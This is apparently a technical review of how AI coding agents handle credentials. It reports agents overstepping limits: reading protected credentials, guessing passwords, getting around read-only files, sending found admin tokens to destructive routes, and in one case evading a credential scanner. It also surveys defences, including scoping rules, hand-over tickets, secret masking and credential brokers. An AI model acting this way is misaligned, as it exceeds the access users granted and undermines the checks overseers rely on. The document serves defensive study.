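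Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that persistence leads agents to seek credentials. Their timing data support this within a run, since agents turned to credentials only after ordinary fixes had failed. The link looks weaker across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the step limit in 90% of its runs but never sought a credential, while GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself before the limit but tried to read protected credentials in 2.9% of its runs. Capping steps would therefore save money but not reliably prevent these attempts.

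Agents also gather credentials when nothing is blocking them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 harmless everyday tasks, each with traps for an agent that does more than the user asked. They tested four agent products and six models in about 7,500 runs. Thirty of the tasks test for what they call credential hoarding, which includes searching the shell command history. In a repeat run of the benchmark, Claude Code fell into these traps 26.7% of the time, Codex CLI 16.7%, OpenHands (another open-source agent) 10.0% and Gemini CLI 9.3%. These rates are higher than Lim and Neo's, probably in part because collecting a password is a smaller step than logging in with it. But collecting a password puts it in the context, which leads to the later copies.

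Because of a setup mistake, Dhuri's harness left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment variables. One OpenCode run listed the variables and printed all four keys, much as NordLayer's coding assistant had printed its own. No run used a key that belonged to another vendor. Agents seem to expose credentials by accident more readily than they use them, although the agents in these runs had no reason to use another company's key.

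Agents will probably meet more obstacles as companies restrict them further. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents under limits typical of large organisations, including a short list of permitted network addresses and no administrator rights. Each limit appeared to the agent only as an ordinary error. Under the strictest settings, every agent's task completion rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Most of the additional failures were runs that timed out or finished with a wrong answer rather than stopping early. The study didn't count attempts to use other credentials, but it shows that agents with fairly recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, still tend to keep working when they meet a restriction. ImpasseBench found its credential requests in that phase of a run.

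### What written instructions achieve

The easiest response is to tell the agent what it may do. Qu and colleagues tested this with two versions of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. When Claude Code ran GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the tasks with the paragraph and in 17.1% without it. Removing the paragraph also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

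The 17.1% figure covers every kind of overstepping, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, so it is not a rate of credential misuse. It also comes from a small, hand-picked set of tasks. In the full benchmark, where the wording and files also varied, stating the limits made a difference of only 2.6 points for the same agent and model. The larger effect also varies between sets of runs, since a repeat of the MiniMax test without the paragraph gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A clear statement of scope probably helps, but builders can't count on it to bring the rate to zero.

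Qu and colleagues interpret the result differently. They think a test that spells out the limits measures whether the agent can match its actions to a list, not whether it can work out the limits itself. Matching actions to a list is still useful to a builder, but users rarely write the list, and "try this one" in the running example gives the agent no limits to match.

A standing rule can fill some of that gap. In a separate test, Lim and Neo asked the same three models to change a read-only file. Without a rule, the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. A read-only error can look like a broken setting that needs fixing, which may explain some of these results. Lim and Neo then added a project instruction that the agent must not edit read-only files or change their permissions, and ran the same 100 sessions again. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around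 the protection in any session. Kimi K3 still did in 13, in at least one of them after acknowledging the rule.

Most of the original behaviour therefore seems to have come from ambiguity, which a one-sentence rule can remove. But the test was about file permissions, and nobody has run the same comparison on the colleague's login. An agent may be less likely to mistake another person's password for a broken setting, which would leave less ambiguity for a rule to remove.

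Dhuri's study comes closer to a direct test. It mainly tested whether a rules file, a page of instructions that a team keeps in a project for agents to read, works as a security control. The file was 278 words long, and the version for the token test had an extra rule: "never use a credential you were not given for the task". Without the file, a token that OpenCode had found reached the service in all five runs. With the file, this happened in none of the five runs, although the agent tried once to send an administrator's token to the destructive route and the gate blocked it. With a neutral file of about the same length and no such rule, the token got through in four runs out of five, which suggests that the content of the rules made the difference.

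Five runs per condition is very few, and Dhuri treats the result as something for the next study to test. Dhuri had also planned to compare agents with and without the rules file both when the gate was present and when it was absent. Because of a script error, these runs all took place behind the gate, except in a test involving a planted software package, which never had a gate. The study therefore can't show what the rules file achieves on its own at the boundaries that the gate protected. This affects the token result less than the others, because the runs with and without the file at least faced the same gate. For forbidden requests in general, the counts were 3 in 45 steps without the file and 2 in 45 with it, which is no evidence either way.

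In the run where OpenCode broke the rule, it sent seven forbidden requests, and the gate stopped all of them. In explaining why the job had failed, its final message cited the rules file's requirement that a second person confirm destructive calls. The rule was available to the agent but hadn't prevented the attempts.

Rules can also do harm when an agent applies them too broadly. In Dhuri's ordinary coding tasks, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The agent had applied one line, about handling repeated requests safely, to parts of the program where the tests didn't expect it. The other three agents read the same line more loosely, and their scores barely changed. A strict rule about credentials could plausibly cause a similar problem by leading an agent to refuse even the login it was supposed to use.

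Other work that Dhuri cites is consistent with the view that written rules help but agents don't always follow them. ContextCov, a tool that turns a project's instructions into checks that run outside the model, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone. In a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent became less likely to comply as it wrote more code. This is a concern because obstacles often come late in a long job.

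Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in a survey of 39 works addresses agents that overstep on harmless tasks, so there isn't much research on enforcing these limits outside the model. The survey gives 17.1% as the highest measured rate of overstepping, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in the benchmark's full set.

### Giving the agent a way to hand over

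The same model overstepped in only 1.1% of tasks when it ran in OpenHands, which by default asks the user before continuing. This gap is much larger than any Qu and colleagues found between models in the same product. OpenHands and Claude Code differ in other ways too, so asking the user may not explain the whole gap, but OpenHands had the lowest rate with each of the three models they tested in all four products.

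Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a tool that ended the run and sent a person a ticket describing the fault, what the agent had tried and what help it needed. Even without the tool, agents could finish honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. Across 8,868 matched pairs of runs with some kind of fault, the number of runs in which the agent tried to read protected credentials fell from 79 to 11 when the tool was available, and the number in which it guessed passwords fell from 110 to 14.

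Part of the drop in unsafe requests came from runs ending sooner, which left less time to try anything. The agents also received instructions on when to use the ticket tool, so the result reflects both the new option and the written rule. The tool worked unevenly across models. The smaller Qwen model filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still produced most of the remaining unsafe requests. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. A needless ticket does little harm, however, compared with a misused administrator's password.

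For the sales report, the ticket would state that the staging database had rejected `report_reader` and request a new password for that account. A hurried user could still reply with the credentials for `sales_admin`, so the reply needs a check as well.

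## Masking secrets before the model reads them or a screen shows them

The check on the user's reply should also cover files and tool results. The procedure has five steps:

1. The harness sends each user message, file and tool result to a scanner before adding it to the context.
2. The scanner marks every string that may be a secret, with its likely type and the strength of the match.
3. The harness blocks the whole text, masks the match or lets it pass.
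4. The model reads what is left.
5. The harness scans again before a reply, a command or a new file reaches a screen, a disk or a commit.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) places the scan between assembling the prompt and calling the model, so that the provider, the application's logs and its traces receive the same placeholders. A harness that saves messages to disk before that point needs to scan them before saving.

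Builders shouldn't assume their harness already does this. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) compared what four harnesses mask in tool output before the model reads it. Hermes Agent masked strings shaped like known credentials, and OpenClaw masked the password in web addresses of the form `user:password@host`. OpenCode and Claude Code masked nothing. OpenClaw's rule covers the compact form of a connection string, but the user in the running example pasted the longer form, which contains `password=`.

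Blocking works well for a user's message, because the user can edit it and send it again. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes a filter that stopped a developer's pasted error report because it contained a live API key. Kenney and colleagues also recommend blocking pasted credentials and offering the user a one-click way to connect the service outside the chat. Blocking a tool result is more disruptive, since the agent loses all the output and meets another obstacle. Masking only the secret usually lets the agent continue. *SafeGPT* chose to warn and redact in less certain cases, after finding that most false alarms came from harmless mentions of internal project names and system designs.

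Blocking the agent from opening certain files is safer still. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, recommends hiding the fixed locations of remote-login keys, cloud logins and package-publishing tokens from every tool, including read-only tools. The guide's own harness doesn't yet do this. Project files that hold secrets, such as `.env`, are harder to hide because the project may not run without them. Hiding too much also causes failures. For example, every Git command fails if the harness hides Git's global configuration file.

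### How a scanner recognises a secret

The simplest method is to look for a known format. Amazon's access keys often start with `AKIA`, followed by a fixed number of characters, so a short pattern can find them with little computation. The pattern also has to identify where the key ends, which is easy to get wrong. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, found that version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it otherwise detected when a comma, an ampersand or a closing bracket came straight after the secret. Those characters are common in code and web addresses. The scanner's own tests missed the problem because they always put the secret in the same kind of position.

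Some formats include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the string. GitHub's access tokens end with one. A scanner can repeat the calculation and dismiss a string that merely looks like a token, but a correct checksum doesn't prove that the token still works.

Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for a nearby keyword such as `password` or `secret`. Most tools combine several methods. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a scanner with 134 format rules, 52 rules that also need a keyword, a detector for connection strings, and a test of how random a string looks.

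A trained classifier learns from examples what secrets and their surroundings look like. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, and it labels each token (a word or part of a word) as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of private information, including secrets. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report that it found 96.5% of the secret tokens in a benchmark of source code, and that 75.0% of the tokens it marked as secret were correct. The filter depends heavily on context, though. In short synthetic examples, it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase just before the value identified it, but 36.1% when the value appeared alone, as it often does in script output.

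*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, also suggests caution. It scored 35 redaction models on 200 documents, from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing private text and for hiding harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 overall but averaged only 0.23 on logs and 0.40 on terminal text, which make up much of what a coding agent reads. The scores cover all kinds of private information, so they don't measure how many passwords it missed. The best large models, working with tools, reached 0.71, but sending text to a remote model to check it for secrets would expose any secrets it contains.

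The last method is to compare the text with secrets the company already keeps in a vault, a protected store for credentials. This can catch a password that looks like an ordinary word, which every other method may miss. It can't catch a password that nobody put in the vault, or one that a program has encoded differently. Very short or common passwords also cause false matches. If someone's password is `sales`, the scanner will mask that word throughout a sales report.

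### Entropy, commit hashes and weak passwords

The usual test for randomness is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the string, the entropy in bits per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In `password`, six letters appear once and `s` appears twice. Each single letter contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, or 2.25 for all six. The `s` contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, so the total is 2.75 bits. By default, *SecretSifter* flags strings that score at least 3.5.

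| String | Length | Entropy | Flagged at 3.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `aaaaaaaa` | 8 | 0.00 | No |
| `password` | 8 | 2.75 | No |
| `hostname` | 8 | 3.00 | No |
| `FAKE-PASSWORD-0000` | 18 | 3.39 | No |
| `k7Qz9xR2mVb4` | 12 | 3.58 | Yes |
| `da39a3ee5e6b4b0d3255bfef95601890afd80709` | 40 | 3.74 | Yes |

This threshold misses the password from the running example. A string of *n* characters can't score above log₂ *n*, so the threshold can't flag any password shorter than 12 characters, however random it is. A threshold low enough to catch `password` would also flag `hostname`.

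The highest-scoring string in the table is the SHA-1 hash of an empty text, which isn't secret. It has the same 40-character format as the hash Git normally gives every commit (a saved set of changes). Commit hashes look random but give no access to anything, and coding agents read them all the time.

Commit hashes also set off false alarms in scanners that use format rules. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the scanner TruffleHog on a large sample of repositories. Its rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of all alarms, many of them for commit hashes or default configuration files. A scanner that ignored every string made up only of hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f) would miss some real keys. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, found 54 exposed keys for a Microsoft service that consist of 32 such characters. It is safer to ignore hashes only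 where Git has printed them as commit identifiers.

### How well the detectors work

Recall is the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) is an independent academic comparison of nine tools, but it is three years old. The newer comparisons by Wang and colleagues, Gorijala and Mishra each include a tool that the authors built, which the table below omits.

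| Comparison | Test material | Tool | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Comparative Study* | Code repositories | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97 suspected secrets from public code, 57 of them real | Gitleaks | 79% | 46% |
| | | GPT-4o, a general model | 72% | 93% |
| Gorijala | 194 credentials in one organisation's web applications | TruffleHog | 90% | 37% |
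| | | SecretFinder | 4% | 32% |
| Mishra | Generated credentials of ten types | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
| | | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |

Across tests, TruffleHog's precision ranges from 6% to 100%, and Gitleaks' recall from 46% to 90%. The tests used different versions and settings, but the test material probably matters at least as much. Mishra's test credentials fell into only ten types, too few for any difference in recall between the tools to be statistically significant. On real web applications, SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms, many triggered by hashes that build software puts in file names.

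Gorijala gave several tools six extra rules for the kinds of credentials common in that organisation. On one subset, the rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. Writing rules for a company's own credential formats may help more than choosing a different scanner.

Scanners still often miss weak passwords. Gorijala's test set had three user passwords, and every scanner except Gorijala's own missed all three. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tool for recording agent runs, lists passwords and connection strings among the known blind spots of its rule-based scanner.

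None of these comparisons used agent sessions. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research focused on detecting secrets written into code, whereas agent skills can print them straight into the context. Builders should therefore test a scanner on their own agents' tool output before relying on any published figure.

### Why most alarms are false when secrets are rare

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if few of the texts it scans contain a secret. Suppose a team's agents receive 10,000 tool results a week, 20 of which contain a secret, and the detector catches 90% of those 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the clean results. These figures are invented, but they aren't unusually pessimistic. Each week the detector would raise 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones.

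The detector catches 18 of the 20 secrets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980 results, or about 200. About 18 of every 218 alarms are therefore real, a precision of about 8%. If 500 of the results contained secrets instead of 20, the same detector would catch 450 and raise 190 false alarms, for a precision of 70%.

The real figures can be worse. When Wang and colleagues had experts check 2,000 randomly chosen TruffleHog alarms, fewer than 3.4% were genuine secrets.

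How much false alarms matter depends on how the harness responds to them. If it stops and asks a person, people will soon learn to click through 200 needless interruptions a week. If it masks the string and can restore the value later, a false alarm does very little harm. A stricter threshold would also reduce the interruptions, but it would let more secrets through, and one missed password can do more harm than hundreds of masked hashes.

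### Placeholders that keep the agent working

Masking can easily remove information that the agent needs. If every path becomes `PATH`, the model can't tell a Python file from a PDF. If every key becomes `API_KEY`, the model may conclude that the key is missing and search for one, which the mask was meant to prevent.

Typed placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]` preserve more information. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a tool that gives the same value the same placeholder each time, so the model can tell that two commands use the same account. The tool keeps a table of the original values and restores them when the reply arrives. Restoring a customer's name is reasonable, but a harness that restored a password would print it on the user's screen.

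Xia and Park (2026) developed this idea for agents in *SlotGuard*. They began with a leak in their own logs, where a command that lists running programs had printed an Azure key. The key was inside a shell expression that supplies a fallback value, so a scanner looking for an ordinary `api_key=` setting could easily have missed it.

SlotGuard runs on the user's side, between the agent and the provider. It replaces the private parts of a path but keeps the folder's role and the file type, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. It replaces a secret with an invented value in the same format, so commands containing it stay syntactically valid. A session table links each substitute to the original. When the model issues a tool call, SlotGuard restores a path only if its placeholder is in the table, has the right type and stays within the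 allowed folders. It restores a secret only if a local tool call needs it, and it keeps the real value out of the text sent back to the model.

The session table also helps with secrets that appear in pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. Ordinary typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of them, which matches the share that were split across the text (200 of 852). SlotGuard also tracks related fragments and altered copies, and leaked none.

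Xia and Park then gave four models 200 short workflow tasks under different kinds of masking.

| Tasks completed with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No masking | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

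Rewriting one turn typically took about 14 millionths of a second, so speed isn't an obstacle. An optional local model that looks for sensitive file names took about three quarters of a second.

These results are encouraging but come from synthetic tasks with planted secrets. In a second test, which used file references from a more realistic benchmark, results with SlotGuard were again close to those without masking, but the models only had to pick the right file, not finish the job. Xia and Park didn't test whether a determined attacker could work out the hidden values from context. The prototype also failed to mask one path to a private key in the administrator's home folder.

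A person reading the transcript may mistake an invented secret for a real leak. Labelled placeholders are clearer for people, but realistic substitutes seem to work better for models. A harness could show the label on screen and send the substitute to the model.

Restoring real values can also leak them into files. If the model writes a report script that contains a substitute, and the harness swaps in the real value when it writes the file, the password ends up in the script. The harness should restore a secret when it opens a connection and leave it masked when it writes a file. The second scan, before the write or the commit, should catch mistakes, but it has to allow registered substitutes or it will flag every one.

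### Replies, screenshots and streamed text

A model that has read a secret may repeat it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes three nearly identical tests in which an agent fails if it prints planted Amazon credentials. The tests differ in whether the credentials are in a `.yml`, `.env` or plain `.txt` file, because agents guard some file types more strictly than others. A scan of the output applies the same rule whichever file the secret came from.

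Command echoes, approval prompts and error messages need the same masking as the model's replies. The approval prompt should still show the host, the account and the operation, since the user can't judge a command without them.

Screenshots are harder to mask because a text scanner can't read pixels. An agent that works in a browser may send a screenshot to the model at every step, so the harness has to mask each image before it joins the context. Where possible, the harness should hide the value on the page before taking the screenshot. Web pages normally show dots in a password field, but a settings page may display a new API key in full. If the harness can't change the page, it can run text recognition on the image, scan the result and cover the matching area with a solid box rather than a blur, since people can sometimes recover blurred text. One misread character can make a format rule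 or an exact match miss the secret, so it is safer not to take screenshots of pages known to display keys.

Streaming causes a simpler problem. Most chat products display a reply as the model writes it, a few characters at a time. If `FAKE-PASS` arrives first and `WORD-0000` arrives next, a scanner that checks each piece separately finds nothing, and the user sees the whole password.

The harness should delay the display slightly so that it can catch secrets that arrive in pieces. If the longest secret on the scanner's list has 18 characters, the harness joins each new piece to the text it is holding, masks any complete match, and then releases everything except the last 17 characters. An unfinished secret can't be longer than that, so no part of it appears too early. When the reply ends, the harness scans the remaining text and releases it. This works only for secrets of known length. A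 private key can run over many lines, so the harness should hold everything after the opening marker until the closing marker arrives. It should also scan text before the terminal wraps long lines, because a line break in the middle of a key can hide it from the scanner.

### Masking the connection string

In the running example, the scanner should let the model and the user see this:

```
host=prod-db.example port=5432 dbname=sales user=sales_admin password=[DB_PASSWORD_1]
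```

Only the password needs masking. An entropy test would miss it, but a keyword rule for `password=` would find it. A comparison with the vault would also find it if the company stores the production password there. The compact form needs its own rule, which should ignore obvious examples. In Mishra's test on real code, six of the ten false alarms from Mishra's own scanner came from a documentation template for a database address, which had the words "username" and "password" in place of real values.

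The host and account name should stay visible so the user can spot a mistake. Some companies treat internal hostnames as private, and SlotGuard hides them from the provider. If a company wants them hidden, the placeholder the model sees should still distinguish production from staging, as `[PROD_DB_HOST_1]` does, and the user's screen should show the real name.

Pattern matching can't be the only control, even with all of this in place. It can miss a password that the user describes instead of typing, as in "the password is the office postcode". OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had evaded a credential scanner, so scanners have to handle evasion as well as accidental disclosure. And if the harness restores the real password whenever the agent connects, masking it as `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` doesn't stop the agent from using it to open the production database.

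## Letting the agent use a credential it cannot read

A credential broker keeps the secret outside the session from the start, whereas masking deals with a secret that has already reached the harness. The agent asks for a connection by name, and a separate service holds the credential and attaches it to the request. The agent can query a database or push code without a password that it could print, copy or save in a script.

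### How a broker handles one request

The smallest change that lets an agent use a credential it cannot read is to remove the credential from the tool's inputs. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a blog post from the login software company Auth0, describes an assistant that sends push notifications. The developer had made the notification service's key one of the tool's inputs. The model had to supply the key, so the developer put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. Auth0's fix is to delete that input. The model then supplies only the device and the message, and the code that runs the tool fetches the key.

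Auth0 also argues that a secret can safely be stored on the agent's machine, even in the same process, if it stays out of the context. That is true if the agent's only tools are fixed functions like this one. But a coding agent with a shell needs its credentials kept where the shell can't reach them, because it can list its own environment variables. NordLayer's assistant and one of Dhuri's OpenCode runs exposed their keys this way.

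*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement like this for agents in healthcare. A second container, called a sidecar, runs next to each agent's container and holds all the credentials, so the agent's container holds none. The agent sends each request to the sidecar, which adds the right credential, forwards the request and returns the response. Before the sidecar was added, an audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, project `.env` files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

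A full broker handles a request in five steps:

1. The agent names a connection, such as `github`, and the operation it wants. It has a list of connection names but no secret values.
2. Ordinary code outside the model checks the request against the rules for that connection. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, the method, the path, the amount of data and what the user is entitled to do.
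3. The broker looks up the credential and attaches it to the request, but only if the request is going to the host approved for that connection.
4. The broker sends the request.
5. The broker removes any secrets from the response and returns the rest to the agent.

Step 3 needs the approved host because some websites repeat back whatever a program sends them. If the broker attached the key to a request for one of those sites, the response would put the key into the context. A redirect could cause the same problem, so the broker should drop the credential whenever a request moves to another host.

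Step 5 is easy to forget because the request worked. Many services let a logged-in user create an API key and return it in the response. An agent with access to that operation could therefore get a credential it can read, even if the broker never reveals its own. The simplest remedy is to block such operations in step 2.

The broker should also discard any credential that the agent adds to a request. Otherwise it would have the same flaw as Dhuri's gate, which let through a token that OpenCode had found.

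*AI Identity* (2026) describes a variant in which the broker gives the agent a short-lived token for a single call instead of making the call itself. This helps when the broker can't handle a service's protocol. The agent receives a credential, but a copy of it is of little use after the call. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes MiniScope, a research system that keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and limits its requests to one session.

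None of this requires much code. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is about 160 lines of Python and decides without calling a model. It blocked four attacks that succeeded against the default set-up, including a confused deputy and the reuse of a stolen token. The attacks came from the paper's own test scenario, so the result is stronger evidence that the checks are simple to implement than that they cover every attack.

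A broker also concentrates risk. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their credentials. A broker that forwards requests can usually read them too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes this point about services that sit between agents and model providers and attach the provider's key. Such a service can read every prompt, response and tool result, and the agent can't tell whether the service has altered a response. Running the broker inside the company avoids sharing that traffic with another vendor, but whoever administers the broker can still read it.

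### Two experiments on a commercial broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, the broker their employer makes. In each of two experiments, they ran Python code in Corvic's sandbox with access to one connection. The first experiment used a connection to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used one to GitHub.

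They ran 16 probes across seven areas and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Five probes tested whether the vault tied the credential to the right host. Ten more, two per area, covered environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other sites, what the calling code could see, and the cloud provider's internal login service. The last one tested whether an authorised request worked. All 16 gave the expected result.

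The GitHub request returned the details of a logged-in account, although the code that made it contained no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 common storage locations. Three sites that echo requests back showed no login header from the vault, and two unrelated APIs received no credential either. One of them, OpenAI's API, returned a missing-login error while the GitHub connection was active.

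The FRED connection failed because the vault had been set up to send the key in a header. FRED expects the key in the web address, so it reported the key as missing. This failure didn't lower the score of 16 out of 16, because Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connection worked.

The failure also weakens the first experiment as evidence. Kenney and colleagues explain that a test needs a successful request as well as a failed leak, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. The FRED experiment had network access but no successful login, so it can't show that the vault withheld a working key from other sites. The GitHub experiment can, but it covered only two of the repeating sites and one unrelated API.

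Repairing the connection would create a smaller problem. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because browsers and servers often log the addresses. If a provider accepts the key only in the address, the broker has to remove it from its own logs and from any error message that includes the address.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because storing a token in a vault doesn't remove its write access. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the smaller drop goes against their commercial interest and seems right. An agent that can't read `sales_admin`'s password can still delete the sales table if the broker lets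 it use the account.

The experiments were small, and Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test redirects, browser tools or an approved host that an attacker had taken over. The results show that this design can work on the paths they tried.

### Supplying a missing credential without pasting it

A broker can attach only the credentials it has. If one is missing or no longer works, someone has to supply a new one, often in the middle of a job. OAuth, the family of standards behind most "allow this app" screens, once let an app collect the user's password and trade it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) now forbids this even for trustworthy apps, because it gives the password more places to leak from and gets people used to typing passwords outside the login page. Pasting a password into a chat carries both risks.

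MCP, the standard for linking models to tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for information during a job, which it calls elicitation. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, the software that connects the agent to the server. In URL mode, the user answers on a web page that the client can't read. The current rule in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) is that "Servers MUST NOT use form mode elicitation to request sensitive information". Servers must use URL mode for sensitive information such as passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials.

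The exchange goes like this:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the server finds that it has no valid credential.
2. The server replies that it needs input and includes a web address.
3. The client shows the user the full address and asks for permission to open it.
4. The user enters the credential on the page, and the server stores it under that user's identity.
5. The client repeats the original call, and the server uses the stored credential.

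The client can't assume that the credential is ready once the user agrees to open the page. The user may agree and then not finish, so the server has to check for itself.

The server must also check who opened the page. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and send the link to another user of the same server. If that person completed the login, the server would attach their access to the attacker's session. The server can prevent this by comparing the login cookie in the browser with the account that started the request.

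Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to code editors, has similar rules. If the editor doesn't support URL mode, the agent must not fall back to a form and has to find another safe method or stop. Without that rule, agents could ask for credentials through a form instead of a secure page in older editors that lack URL mode.

These rules cover requests made through the protocols. They don't stop a model from writing "please send me the password" in the chat, or a user from pasting one unprompted. A builder still needs the scanner on user messages, and the scanner can offer the secure page when it blocks a password.

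If the service supports OAuth, the user can approve access on a consent screen instead of typing a secret into the tool's page. The page sends the user to the service's own login screen, which shows the access the tool is requesting. After the user approves, the service sends the tool's server a one-time code, which the server exchanges for a token. In MCP, the server must keep that token and never pass it to the client.

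When an agent runs on a remote machine without a browser, the harness can use a **device code**. It shows a short code and a web address, and the user uses them on a phone or laptop to log in and approve the request. However, an attacker can start a login and send the code to someone else. If that person approves the request, the attacker gets access without stealing a password. IETF's *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* warns that only the user's judgement protects this step.

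The attack is becoming common. *Alert* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team ThaiCERT, cites Push Security's finding that the number of phishing pages using device codes had grown about 37-fold by early 2026. The harness should start the login and display the code itself, because if the agent did it, hostile text on a web page could persuade it to pass on an attacker's code as its own.

An agent working in a browser can pause at a login page and let the user log in. The harness has to stop taking screenshots and reading the page until the user hands back control. Agent Client Protocol similarly requires its secure pages to open where the model can't inspect the page or the user's input.

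The user can take over to log in on almost any website, including those that require a second login factor. But the agent can then do anything the account can do until the session ends. An agent that can read the browser's files may also be able to copy the session cookie. A separate account with fewer rights is safer than the user's own.

### Reducing what a credential can do

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend giving each token only the access its task requires. A token should work on one server, or a few at most, and only for certain actions. The server has to check every request against these limits and refuse any that falls outside them.

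The easiest step is to use separate accounts for reading and writing. An agent writing a report only needs to read data, so its account shouldn't be able to change any. This works even for an old database that accepts only passwords. It also doesn't depend on the broker recognising dangerous commands, which it could miss because a query that looks like a read can call a function that changes data.

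Limiting a credential to a single task is harder. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a type of operation, whereas a task needs one operation with specific details. A scope for reading sales would normally cover every month and every customer, even if the user wanted only November's total. The paper proposes a check tied to the user's task, but services would have to adopt it. A database administrator can get much of the benefit now by creating a view (a saved query that works like a table) that contains only the monthly totals.

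A broker can use token exchange to trade a broad token for a narrower one. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the request includes a token for the user, the target service and the access the new token should have. It can also include a token for the agent. The new token can then record that the agent is acting for the user, which the standard calls delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. *AI Identity* warns that agents often reuse the user's token, which makes it hard to tell later who did what.

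Token exchange gives the agent a narrower token but doesn't cancel the broad one, so it has little benefit if the agent has already read the broad token. Also, when a request lists several services and several scopes, the new token gets every scope at every service. A broker that requests read access to production and write access to staging together is therefore also requesting write access to production. It should request a separate token for each service.

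Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how a login service can tie a token to the public key of a pair that the client creates. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The server refuses the request if the signature doesn't match, so a thief who copies only the token from a log can't use it.

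The DPoP signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so it isn't evidence that the user approved a particular query. Code running inside the client can also sign its own requests, which Fett and colleagues say DPoP can't prevent. When the client is an agent, the broker should therefore hold the private key, because the token and the key can leak together if the key is in a file the agent can read.

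Fett and colleagues also say that restricting tokens to one server has proved too cumbersome for many organisations, and they consider key binding more robust. A broker should make the restriction easier, since it already has an approved host for each connection. The two methods limit different kinds of misuse, so builders should use both where they can.

### A 15-minute token and a 90-day key

Jones and Hardt recommend that tokens last an hour or less, especially where leaks are likely, as they are in an agent session. Suppose a company issues a 15-minute token and a 90-day key at the same time, and a script prints both into a log five minutes later. A thief could use the token for at most 10 more minutes, but could use the key for almost 90 days unless someone revokes it first.

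| What happens after the leak | Time the thief can use the token | Time the thief can use the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thief reads the log at once and nobody notices | 10 minutes | 89 days, 23 hours and 55 minutes |
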